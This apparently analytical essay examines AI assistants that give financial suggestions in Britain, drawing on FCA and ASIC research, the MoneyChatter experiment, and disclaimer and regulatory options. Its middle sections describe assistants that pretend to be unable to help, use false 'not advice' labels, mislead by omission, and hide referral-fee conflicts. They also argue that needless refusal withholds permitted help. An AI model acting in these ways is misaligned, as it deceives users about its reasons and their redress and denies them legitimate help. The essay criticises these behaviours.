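People also trust AI for some things and not others. Yonder found that 71% of people who had used AI trusted it to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. At least 48% therefore trusted it to give useful guidance but did not say they trusted it to avoid misleading information. It is reasonable to see a knowledgeable friend who is sometimes wrong this way, but users who see AI this way have to work out which of its answers are wrong.

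Yonder also divided people who use AI at least monthly into "uncritical" users, who trusted it to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them, and "critical" users, who did not. 39% of uncritical users thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of critical users. Uncritical users were also more than twice as likely to call AI's financial information reliable. The users who most need to be told that they have no protection therefore seem to be the least likely to doubt AI's answers.

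### Users ask for suggestions

Many customers use an AI assistant for suggestions about what to do, even if its provider describes it as a source of information. Yonder found that 72% of people who used AI in managing their money had it summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do, based on information they provided. Nearly a quarter uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

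Mills describes current use as mainly assistive, meaning that people still make the final decision themselves. People who pay a human adviser also decide for themselves whether to follow the recommendation. A suggestion based on what a user has disclosed would be investment advice in ESMA's sense if it also named an investment. Most of these users evidently believed that they could get such a suggestion from an assistant, and presumably they often got one.

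People seem to have acted more cautiously afterwards. Among those who used AI when shopping for an investment, 78% compared its advice with other sources, 13% spoke to a person at a financial firm, 18% followed the AI's suggestion and 6% ignored it. For the other products in the chart, between 14% and 25% followed the AI's suggestion.

Those figures probably understate the influence of AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer, but someone who compared the AI's suggestion with a website and then bought the suggested fund might have ticked only the box for comparing. "Comparing" could also mean anything from reading two prospectuses to glancing at a search page. In interviews by Thinks Insight & Strategy, participants who said they checked AI answers described checks ranging from a quick Google search to a conversation with an expert. Some said they had become more trusting over time.

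### Customers who dealt with people

People were confused about advice long before chatbots existed. Callus and Craig (2014), of NMG Consulting, reported on an FCA study of 92 investors who had bought without a personal recommendation. The large majority knew they had bought without advice, especially those who bought online. They recognised advice mainly by an explicit fee and a recommendation tailored to their circumstances.

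In a small number of cases, participants weren't sure whether they had received regulated advice. These participants had usually spoken to somebody, including in a meeting at a bank branch and a phone call with an insurer. They felt that the representative had suggested a particular product, especially when the conversation had narrowed their choice. None could remember hearing that the service was for information only. Participants often wanted advice and asked for it outright, with questions such as "What would you do?"

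Callus and Craig counted these customers as confused because, when pressed, they agreed that they had paid no fee and received no tailored recommendation. Some may still have been right that they received advice, since advice can be free and a recommendation can be implied. A customer's impression that "he suggested that one" may be better evidence of whether she was advised than her later agreement that she wasn't.

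An AI assistant gives mixed signals by these standards. It is online and often free, which should suggest that it is not advising. But it also converses, asks about the user's plans and narrows the options, which are the features that made a branch meeting feel like advice. The 2014 research can't show which signals matter more to a chatbot's users, because its participants bought either from people or from websites that didn't converse.

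Customers can also believe they have fewer rights than they do. Nearly all the participants thought that they alone were responsible for the decision, including those who felt that the provider had guided them to a product. One building society customer said that "if you've been rightly or wrongly advised, it's your responsibility really". This belief is wrong for regulated advice. If a bank's assistant ends up recommending a product under a "not financial advice" notice, the customer could have a valid complaint but strongly believe that she has none.

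### Australians after the warning

Australian law requires firms to warn customers when advice is only general, so researchers there could test whether the warning works. *Financial advice* (2019), from the regulator ASIC, reports a survey in which Whereto Research asked people about advice scenarios and what an adviser owed them. The main results appear in ASIC's announcement and in ifa, a trade publication for advisers.

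| What the survey tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified general advice | 53% |
| Correctly identified personal advice | 19% |
| Wrongly thought a general adviser must consider their circumstances | 38% |
| Still thought so when given the warning | Nearly 40% |
| Knew that a personal adviser must act in their best interests | 45% |

After receiving the warning, nearly four in ten people held the belief it was meant to correct. If the two questions were comparable, the warning made no visible difference. Westpac's customers heard a similar warning, and there is little reason to think they understood it any better.

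People were even worse at recognising personal advice than general advice, and more than half didn't know about the duty that comes with it. This fits the British interviews. Customers overestimate their protection, but many also have no clear idea where the boundary is, so a label that depends on knowing it is of little use to them.

ASIC later tested whether a better label would help. It found no evidence that changing the words "general advice", even by adding "only", would measurably affect how personal people thought the advice was, what they thought the provider owed them, or whether they saw a need for further information (Goh, 2021). ASIC reported that about eight in ten people thought it important to look further, whichever label the researchers used. The Financial Planning Association, which represents advisers, strongly criticised the regulator's decision to keep the label.

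Context seems to have mattered more than wording. In discussing how people perceive general advice, ASIC pointed to whether they already had a relationship with the adviser, had asked directly what would be best for them, and had given some personal details. All three can easily be true of a chat with an assistant that remembers its user, so a label on its answer may do little to change how the user perceives it.

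Participants in the Thinks Insight & Strategy study were more responsive to warnings about AI. Notices that regulation was in place increased their trust. Warnings that they would be personally responsible for the outcome made them pause, and they said they would check the answer, perhaps with a financial expert. A warning about responsibility may work better than a label because it doesn't require people to know the difference between two kinds of advice. But the participants were reacting to hypothetical cases and knew that researchers were asking about warnings, so someone who has just received a helpful answer may behave differently.

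### A chatbot against a web page

The best British evidence on what people do with an assistant's information, rather than what they say, is an experiment by FCA staff. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) gave 9,305 adults a choice of savings account and compared a chatbot with an ordinary question-and-answer page.

Participants played a saver who could put away £200 a month, already had emergency savings, wouldn't need the money for a year, and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They chose between an easy access account, a fixed term account, a regular saver and a cash ISA. The regular saver was the right answer. The experimenters assigned each person at random to one of three kinds of help:

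- a page of questions and answers written by people, on which users could open each answer;
- the same page, with the option of also opening a chatbot called MoneyChatter;
- MoneyChatter alone.

MoneyChatter was in effect an information-only assistant. A language model wrote its responses in advance, under an instruction that it "must not provide financial advice in this instance under any circumstances", and the researchers selected the best ones. Participants could click on up to three prepared follow-up questions but couldn't type their own, and nobody told them that an AI had written the answers.

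With the page alone, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference, but the share was about 37% with the chatbot alone.

Participants who had only the chatbot understood the products nearly as well as the others. *Money talks* reports in its annexes that people with the page answered 85% of the questions about savings accounts correctly, and those with only the chatbot scored two percentage points lower. The two groups did not differ significantly on compound interest. The chatbot-only group had therefore learned most of the facts but was worse at using them to choose a product. A provider that tested only whether users understood its assistant's information would have missed most of the harm.

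Part of the problem was that about a quarter of the people who had only the chatbot never opened it, and so saw no guidance. If they had picked one of the four accounts at random, and everyone else had done as well as people with the page, the group would have scored about 43%, which accounts for half of the 12-point gap. The rest probably has something to do with the chatbot itself. Participants who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question were presumably more interested in the task than average, but even they chose correctly only 40% of the time.

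We can't tell from the experiment what that something was, because the page and the chatbot differed in both wording and layout. Ahmed and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and specific to their context, and note that a more dynamic chatbot might have done better. A live assistant in 2026 would let the saver ask which account paid the most on £200 a month, and would probably answer correctly. It might also tell her which one to choose, which would improve her score but break the instruction. All the participants used desktops or laptops, and none had real money at stake.

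### Liking the help and getting good help

After the savings task, participants who had seen a chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. This included the group that had only the chatbot and had made the worst choices. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for scores on the compound interest questions, which came just before the survey and might have made participants feel confident.

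The participants apparently couldn't tell that the chatbot had served them badly, which is not surprising, since people who buy a savings account aren't told afterwards whether they chose well. A bank that judged its assistant by customer satisfaction could therefore conclude that a harmful change was an improvement. Ahmed and colleagues cite a related FCA experiment on credit decisions made by AI. More complex explanations made people more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but they were sometimes worse at doing so.

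They also cite an earlier trial in which an automated tool did advise people on repaying their debts. The tool significantly improved borrowers' decisions, but on average they were willing to pay more for it than it saved them. The researchers suggest that people may value being spared the effort and worry of choosing.

The tasks and tools differed, so the contrast with MoneyChatter proves little about advice in general. But it gives some reason to doubt that an assistant protects its users by refusing to recommend. A regular saver account was the right answer for the person in the savings experiment, and half of those with the best available information still got it wrong.

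### Knowing the rules and relying less

The FCA survey gives some reason to doubt that people would rely on a chatbot less if they learned it was unregulated. Of its respondents, 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI cites, and 73% knew that it can provide inaccurate information. Yet 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on what the AI produced. If all three figures cover the whole sample, at least 24% of respondents both accepted the need to check and approved of relying on the AI alone. Some may have meant that they would check the AI's sources and look no further. Others probably knew the correct advice about AI but didn't connect it with their own decisions.

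Knowledge of legal status has even less bearing on behaviour, because it concerns what happens after a loss. The woman with £20,000 can learn that ChatGPT has no ombudsman and still not know whether the cheaper fund suits her. If she thinks the answer is right, she has little reason to expect a loss, so the missing protection may seem irrelevant. The 2014 investors who knew that the decision was theirs alone still took shortcuts documented by the FCA, such as choosing the default fund or staying with their existing bank, and a minority bought a different product from the one they thought they had.

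Someone can wrongly believe that the FCA supervises ChatGPT and still ask a human adviser before moving her pension, because the sum is large. Her belief would be worth correcting because she is entitled to know what protection she has, but the correction would not change what she does.

A disclaimer can change what users believe about their redress without changing how much they rely on an assistant's answer, or the reverse, so a test has to measure both. A researcher could show the disclaimer to half the users, then ask all of them what redress they have after reading the answer and record which fund they choose. The researcher would also need to vary the quality of the answers, because relying less on an assistant is only an improvement when the assistant is wrong.

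Suppose that 60 in 100 users follow the assistant when it points to a suitable fund, and 60 in 100 follow it when it points to an unsuitable one. A disclaimer that cuts both figures to 45 reduces reliance, and a provider could report that as a success, but it deters as many people from following good answers as bad ones. A more useful warning might leave the first figure at 58 and cut the second to 30. To do that, it would probably have to include something specific to the answer, such as that the assistant never asked whether the user had other savings to pay for a new roof.

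## Ways for an assistant to be honest about its limits

"I am not authorised to advise" describes the provider's legal status, which anyone can check on the FCA's public register. The similar-sounding "I am not advising you" describes the conversation, and any reply can make it false. When a general-purpose assistant tells Martin that Larkfield World fits him better, it has advised him, so only the first disclaimer is still true.

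A bank with permission to advise may still use an assistant that only quotes charges. That assistant could truthfully say that it isn't advising, but not that the bank isn't authorised to advise. The usual disclaimer, "this is not financial advice", could be read as either claim. Some users will also take it to mean that they have nobody to complain to, which can be wrong if the assistant belongs to a bank.

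A provider can safely state its status at the top of every conversation. But a statement there that the assistant is not advising is only a prediction, because the assistant hasn't written its replies yet. That statement would be more accurate at the end, when the user can check it against the replies. For example, the assistant could write, "I have compared the charges and nothing else."

The FCA's request for better disclaimers in October 2026 gave providers a reason to fix the wording. In the speech that Grice quotes, Jessica Rusu wanted consumers to understand "the limits of financial information and advice generated by their models". She accepts that the models generate advice, so a provider would hardly satisfy the request by saying that its model gives none. The FCA set no deadline, according to EconoTimes. In November it added that providers should back their disclaimers with operational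 safeguards (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). If that means a provider needs some way of stopping its assistant from doing what the disclaimer rules out, the safeguards matter more than consistency, because every provider could use the same false disclaimer.

An accurate notice for a general-purpose assistant might read: "No financial regulator has authorised this service to give advice. It might still express opinions about what you should do. If you act on them and lose money, you probably can't go to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme." The usual disclaimer is wrong on the second point, though a provider's lawyers would presumably dislike that sentence.

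### Four ways to mislead a user

Martin asks whether he should wait for prices to fall before buying Larkfield World. The assistant replies, "This isn't advice, but waiting rarely pays, so I'd put the £16,000 in this week." The label "this isn't advice" is false, because the assistant goes on to recommend buying. The label would be harmless only if both sides knew it was a legal formula, no more literal than "yours sincerely", and the surveys of users give little reason to think that they do. The assistant should either leave out the recommendation or replace the label with a statement of its own status.

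An assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false, through the facts it chooses to emphasize. Suppose Priya uploads the documents for an old workplace pension and asks about moving it to a new plan. The assistant tells her that the new plan has lower charges, more funds and a better app. All of this is true, but the assistant doesn't mention that the old pension guarantees a generous annuity rate, which she would lose by moving.

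An honest assistant doesn't have to mention everything, since every answer leaves something out. A workable test is whether Priya would assume the list covers what matters to her decision. If she would, the assistant should either mention the guarantee or tell her that it compared only charges and features and didn't look for benefits she might give up. The second option is less helpful, but she would at least know what to check.

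Assistants pretend to be unable to help so often that users may no longer notice. An assistant can say "I can't help with that" for several quite different reasons, each of which it could state accurately instead.

| Real reason for not answering | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| The assistant lacks a fact about the user | "I don't know whether you have other savings" |
| Nobody could know the answer | "Nobody can tell which fund will do better over fifteen years" |
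| The provider has ruled it out | "This service doesn't choose between funds for customers" |
| The law restricts it | "In the UK, firms generally need authorisation to recommend a named fund" |

The reason an assistant gives for not answering affects what the user should do next. A user who is told that the provider has ruled out an answer knows she might get one elsewhere, while one who is told "I can't" may conclude that her question has no answer. Pretended inability also favours users who know how to get around it. An assistant that has told Martin it can't answer may do so fluently if he asks what a typical adviser would tell a 41-year-old with fifteen years to invest. A less confident user would believe the refusal and leave without an answer. A bank that wants to keep its instructions private can still let the assistant admit that a limit exists.

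An undisclosed commercial interest can affect an answer that is otherwise fair. Suppose an assistant names three investment platforms, and one of them pays the assistant's maker £40 for each new customer. The list may be reasonable, but the user would want to know about the £40 and whether the assistant left out platforms that don't pay. Mills expects such arrangements to spread among general-purpose tools, and mentions referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing". TheCityUK's evidence to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, describes AI-enabled platforms that are beginning to let consumers buy general insurance directly. If an assistant both compares products and takes the order, its maker has an obvious reason to favour companies that pay commission.

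Disclosing a financial interest may not be enough if the assistant still steers users toward it. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring American brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. Disclosure alone would not have satisfied the rule. Firms objected that the proposal covered far too many ordinary tools, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Even if the rule had been adopted, it would have applied only to brokers and advisers, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant who was neither could have kept taking referral fees.

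A better disclaimer fixes only the first of these failures, the contradictory label. The other three depend on what the assistant says, so a provider has to decide how the assistant should respond when someone like Martin asks which fund to buy.

### Confining the assistant to approved facts

An assistant that answers questions is most cautious when it gives only facts that compliance staff have approved. The great advantage of this policy is that outsiders can check it. A supervisor can read the approved passages, and the provider can make the most important ones compulsory. If the assistant states how narrow its service is, its promise to give only information can be close to true.

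The main objection is that the user still has to make the decision, often without knowing how to weigh the facts, as happened in the FCA's savings experiment. The assistant could still show Martin one approved fact and leave out another that matters more.

A provider could reduce this problem by approving comparisons instead of separate facts. Whenever the assistant discusses the two Larkfield funds, it would have to show their charges, holdings and main risks side by side. This is practical for a bank with thirty funds, but hardly so for a general-purpose assistant, whose users also ask about mortgages, debts, pensions and insurance, and whose situations all differ.

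People who can't afford advice pay nothing for this service, but they get the least from it because they are less likely to have someone else to turn to, while a well-off saver can take the same facts to an adviser. The FCA's 2014 review of non-advised services found that wary firms were leaving out useful tools. A library of approved passages could easily shrink in the same way, because staff may get into trouble for approving a passage that goes wrong but seldom for leaving one out.

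### Declining and referring the user to a professional

Some decisions are too large or too hard to reverse for an assistant to advise on when it knows little about the person. British law requires people to take advice before giving up a defined-benefit pension (one that promises an income based on salary and service) worth more than £30,000. If someone asks whether to transfer such a pension, the assistant should tell them to see an adviser. That answer is honest about the assistant's status and makes no recommendation about the transfer that anyone could misread.

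Telling people to see an adviser works badly as a policy for all financial questions, because so few people use advisers that most who are told to see one probably won't. Price is an obstacle for small sums. If an adviser charged Martin £800 for a single recommendation, that would be 5% of his savings. The difference in charges between his two funds is only about £16 a year, so he would need fifty years to recover the fee from lower charges alone. A good adviser might still save him from a much larger mistake, such as investing money he needs for something else, but he can't know that in advance.

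Mills estimates that £300 billion is held in low-interest accounts. If a third of that moved to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would earn about £2 billion more a year. People seldom need a professional to move cash to a better account, and advice on ordinary savings accounts generally falls outside Article 53. An assistant that also declined these questions would withhold help that the advice rules don't restrict.

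Declining also tends to involve pretending to be unable to help. A capable model can usually explain how a good adviser would approach the question, and a user who has seen it do so won't believe it can't. She may ask a less cautious assistant instead.

When an assistant refers a user elsewhere, it is more honest to say what she will get there and what it will cost. In Britain, MoneyHelper gives free guidance on money, and people aged 50 or over with a defined-contribution pension can have a free Pension Wise appointment. The assistant should mention that neither service will tell her which product to buy. People who can't afford an adviser could at least use these services straight away.

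The last of the Mills Review's seven priority recommendations is that the FCA consider developing a public-interest financial capability service that uses AI. This would give assistants another place to send people. The service would have no products to sell, but it would face the same choice between giving facts and giving opinions. EconoTimes reports that the FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work but doesn't identify the one left out, so it is unclear whether this service is among the six.

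### Letting an authorised firm recommend openly

An authorised firm can avoid the false label by giving advice and calling it advice. Under the full suitability duty, its assistant would do everything a human adviser has to do and call the result a personal recommendation.

AI might make financial advice cheap enough for people with modest savings. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that leaders of wealth and advice businesses particularly welcomed the parts of the Mills Review about cutting the cost of advice or offering other kinds of guidance. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which makes behavioural software for wealth managers, is more doubtful. He warns in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone won't close the advice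 gap, and that firms will need "auditable suitability logic". His company has an interest in saying so, but a language model's fluent explanation of a recommendation is indeed weak evidence of how the model reached it, so a firm would need a separate record of which facts ruled products in or out.

Since April 2026, British firms with specific permission have also been able to offer targeted support, a lighter option that covers pensions and retail investments.

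1. The firm defines a group of customers by characteristics that they share.
2. It prepares a suggestion in advance that should suit people in that group.
3. It checks that a particular customer belongs to the group and that nothing it knows about her makes the suggestion unsuitable.
4. It gives her the suggestion and makes clear that it designed it for the group, without assessing all her circumstances.

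A bank might define a group of customers who hold more than a year's spending in cash, have no expensive debts and don't expect to need the money for at least five years. It could suggest that they invest some of the surplus in a diversified fund. An adviser under the full suitability duty would ask about much more.

The FCA gave "People like you buy this product" as one of its examples of an implied recommendation. Targeted support lets a firm say something similar openly, as long as it has worked out who "people like you" are and what would be good for them. An honest version would be: "We suggest this for customers with at least a year's spending in cash, no expensive debts and no need for the money within five years. We haven't looked at the rest of your finances." The customer can then see whether the description fits her.

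This is difficult in conversation because the firm designs its groups in advance, but a customer can mention at any moment that she expects to lose her job. Mills points out that targeted support differs from the output of general-purpose tools, which may draw on a user's own prompts and data. A bank's assistant that remembers its customers has the same kind of detail about them. If it ignored her news and kept the same suggestion, the customer would reasonably assume that it had taken the news into account. If it adjusted the suggestion for her, it would be moving towards a personal recommendation. The sensible course is to withdraw the suggestion, explain why, and offer full advice or a referral. A language model could handle the questions and explanations while a separate system decided whether the fixed suggestion applied.

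The main objection to firms making open recommendations is that they mostly recommend what they sell. A bank's assistant may recommend the best of the bank's funds for Martin even though a competitor has a cheaper one. Customers will expect a bank to promote its own products but may not realise that the assistant never looked at any others. The assistant should tell them this next to the recommendation, since few people will look for it in the terms of service.

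Australia has considered a more radical way to make the label on advice match what the provider does. The Quality of Advice Review (2022), which the lawyer Michelle Levy wrote for the Australian government, proposed treating advice as personal whenever the provider gave it in a personal interaction and held information about the client's situation or goals. Banks and pension funds could have given such advice under a simpler duty to give good advice, while professional advisers would have kept a duty to act in the client's best interests. Levy also proposed dropping the compulsory warning on general advice. More conversations would have counted as personal advice, probably including the Westpac calls, but many would have carried lighter duties. Consumer advocates worried about letting large institutions sell under a weaker standard, and the government has taken up only parts of the package.

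Targeted support could be the most useful regulated option for people who can't afford an adviser. A firm can cover its cost from product charges instead of billing for each suggestion, although customers still pay those charges. But firms choose which groups to serve, and they have little commercial reason to design suggestions for someone with £300 in savings and a payday loan. It is also discouraging that several major firms decided simplified advice wouldn't be profitable.

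### A candid view from a general-purpose assistant

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already reach people no bank is trying to serve. Under the fourth policy, if Martin asked a general-purpose assistant for an opinion, it would give one and be accurate about the opinion's basis and limits. It might say: "From what you've told me, I'd choose Larkfield World, because you have fifteen years and could wait out a fall in its value. I don't know whether you have debts or emergency savings, and either could change my answer. No regulator has authorised me to advise you, and you probably can't go to the ombudsman if this goes wrong."

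This answer avoids all four failures, as long as nobody is paying for the choice of fund. It doesn't claim to be anything other than advice, and it names the missing facts that matter most. It also gives many people what they already ask for. It fits Mills's own scheme for describing AI, in which one of the five stages of autonomy, "consultant", is an AI that compares options and makes recommendations while the human decides.

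The main objection is that the answer may be illegal in Britain. It gives an opinion on the merits of a particular investment, and if the provider offers it by way of business, the opinion probably falls within Article 53. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence, and telling the customer that the provider is unauthorised is no defence.

A provider that deliberately adopted this policy would also weaken the FCA's argument that general-purpose assistants aren't set up to help with financial advice, because designing an assistant to ask about emergency savings, weigh the answers and present a view would look like setting it up to advise. The FCA's position therefore creates a perverse incentive, since a provider runs less legal risk if its assistant sometimes recommends funds by accident, after a disclaimer, than if it takes care to make the recommendations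 good.

The assistant could reduce the risk by being candid about the larger decision without recommending a specific product. It might tell someone with spare cash and a long horizon that a low-cost, diversified share fund would probably serve her better than a savings account. This is generic advice, and the choice between a fund and a savings account usually matters far more than which of two similar funds she buys. The assistant should also give its real reason for not recommending a specific product. Martin is a harder case because he has already narrowed the choice to two funds.

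Authorised firms have a different objection, that the rules would be unequal. A bank that tells Martin which fund suits him takes on the suitability duty, while a general-purpose assistant would need only an honest paragraph about its limits. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and financial advisers, told International Adviser that any change to the perimeter should involve "maintaining a level playing field for regulated firms". The objection is fair where the bank and the assistant are doing the same thing, but regulators could address it either by putting more duties on the assistant or, as they have with targeted support, by taking some off the bank.

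The lack of redress is a serious problem, and an assistant's honesty doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 savers follow a candid assistant's suggestions, and 90 of them gain £300 each while the other 10 lose £2,000 each. The group gains £27,000 and loses £20,000, so the average saver is £70 better off. If the only alternative was to do nothing, following the assistant has helped the group overall. But ten people have lost £2,000 with no ombudsman to turn to, and that loss matters much more to someone who has only £5,000 than to a wealthy household.

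These invented numbers could be far too generous or too harsh, and nobody has published the data needed to replace them. They still illustrate why average benefit is a poor reason to dismiss redress. People who can't afford advice would gain most from the candid answer, since it is free and they have the fewest alternatives, but they are also the least able to absorb the losses from a bad one. A provider could limit those losses by having its assistant hold back when a decision is irreversible or when the user would be risking money needed for rent or food.

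### What the FCA could still change

Whether a British provider can safely offer a candid view depends largely on what the FCA does about its perimeter, the boundary between regulated and unregulated services. The Mills Review found that general-purpose tools already influence decisions through conversations that resemble guidance or advice, and that services very like regulated ones could become established outside the perimeter "before oversight adapts". It saw the same boundary problem in debt, savings, pensions and mortgages as in investments.

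Its first recommendation was that the FCA review how people use these tools and what harm they suffer. The FCA would also examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation, when a general-purpose tool is advising by way of business, and how the rules on promoting and arranging investments apply. It could then amend its guidance, recommend a new perimeter to the government or change nothing. Mills wanted this done within three to six months of July 2026, by early January 2027 at the latest.

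The FCA doesn't appear to have published a decision on the perimeter by early December. The closest it has come is *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), a page of expectations issued on 24 November. Albu reports that the page lists financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation, and warns that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need. The FCA acknowledged that the personal context available to language models complicates these questions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that the FCA also expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to come to need it later.

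Stan describes the line as the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That fairly captures the FCA's main worry, software that moves money or arranges borrowing, but it leaves out advice. An assistant that tells Martin to buy Larkfield World has gone beyond giving information even if he places the order himself. The November page seems to add little about that case.

The FCA isn't pressing for new legislation, and its chief executive has argued for acting without it. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) told an industry audience that "legislation will never keep up" with technology, and that the FCA had intervened on Buy Now Pay Later credit during the roughly six years it took to bring it under FCA regulation. The comparison is encouraging for anyone who wants quick action on assistants, although Buy Now Pay Later lending is a narrower business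 to regulate than a tool that answers questions on almost any subject.

Mills also suggested preparing measures short of full authorisation. One is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who carries it on to become an authorised firm. This could suit the candid policy well. The rules might require a general-purpose assistant that expresses views on investments to state its status accurately, name the important facts it lacks and disclose any payment connected with a product. The provider would then have definite duties of honesty without being subject to the full suitability regime. But the Treasury would first have to make regulations, and would need to specify in them whether an assistant covered by the new rules was still breaking Article 53.

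Consumer law might deal with some of the honesty failures sooner. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, through false statements or omissions, in ways likely to affect their purchasing decisions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce this itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Mills recommended that the FCA ask for direct powers under the Act too. A hidden referral fee looks like the easiest case. A false "I am not advising you" would be harder, because the CMA would have to show that the sentence was likely to change what people did, and research suggests that many users take little notice of disclaimers.
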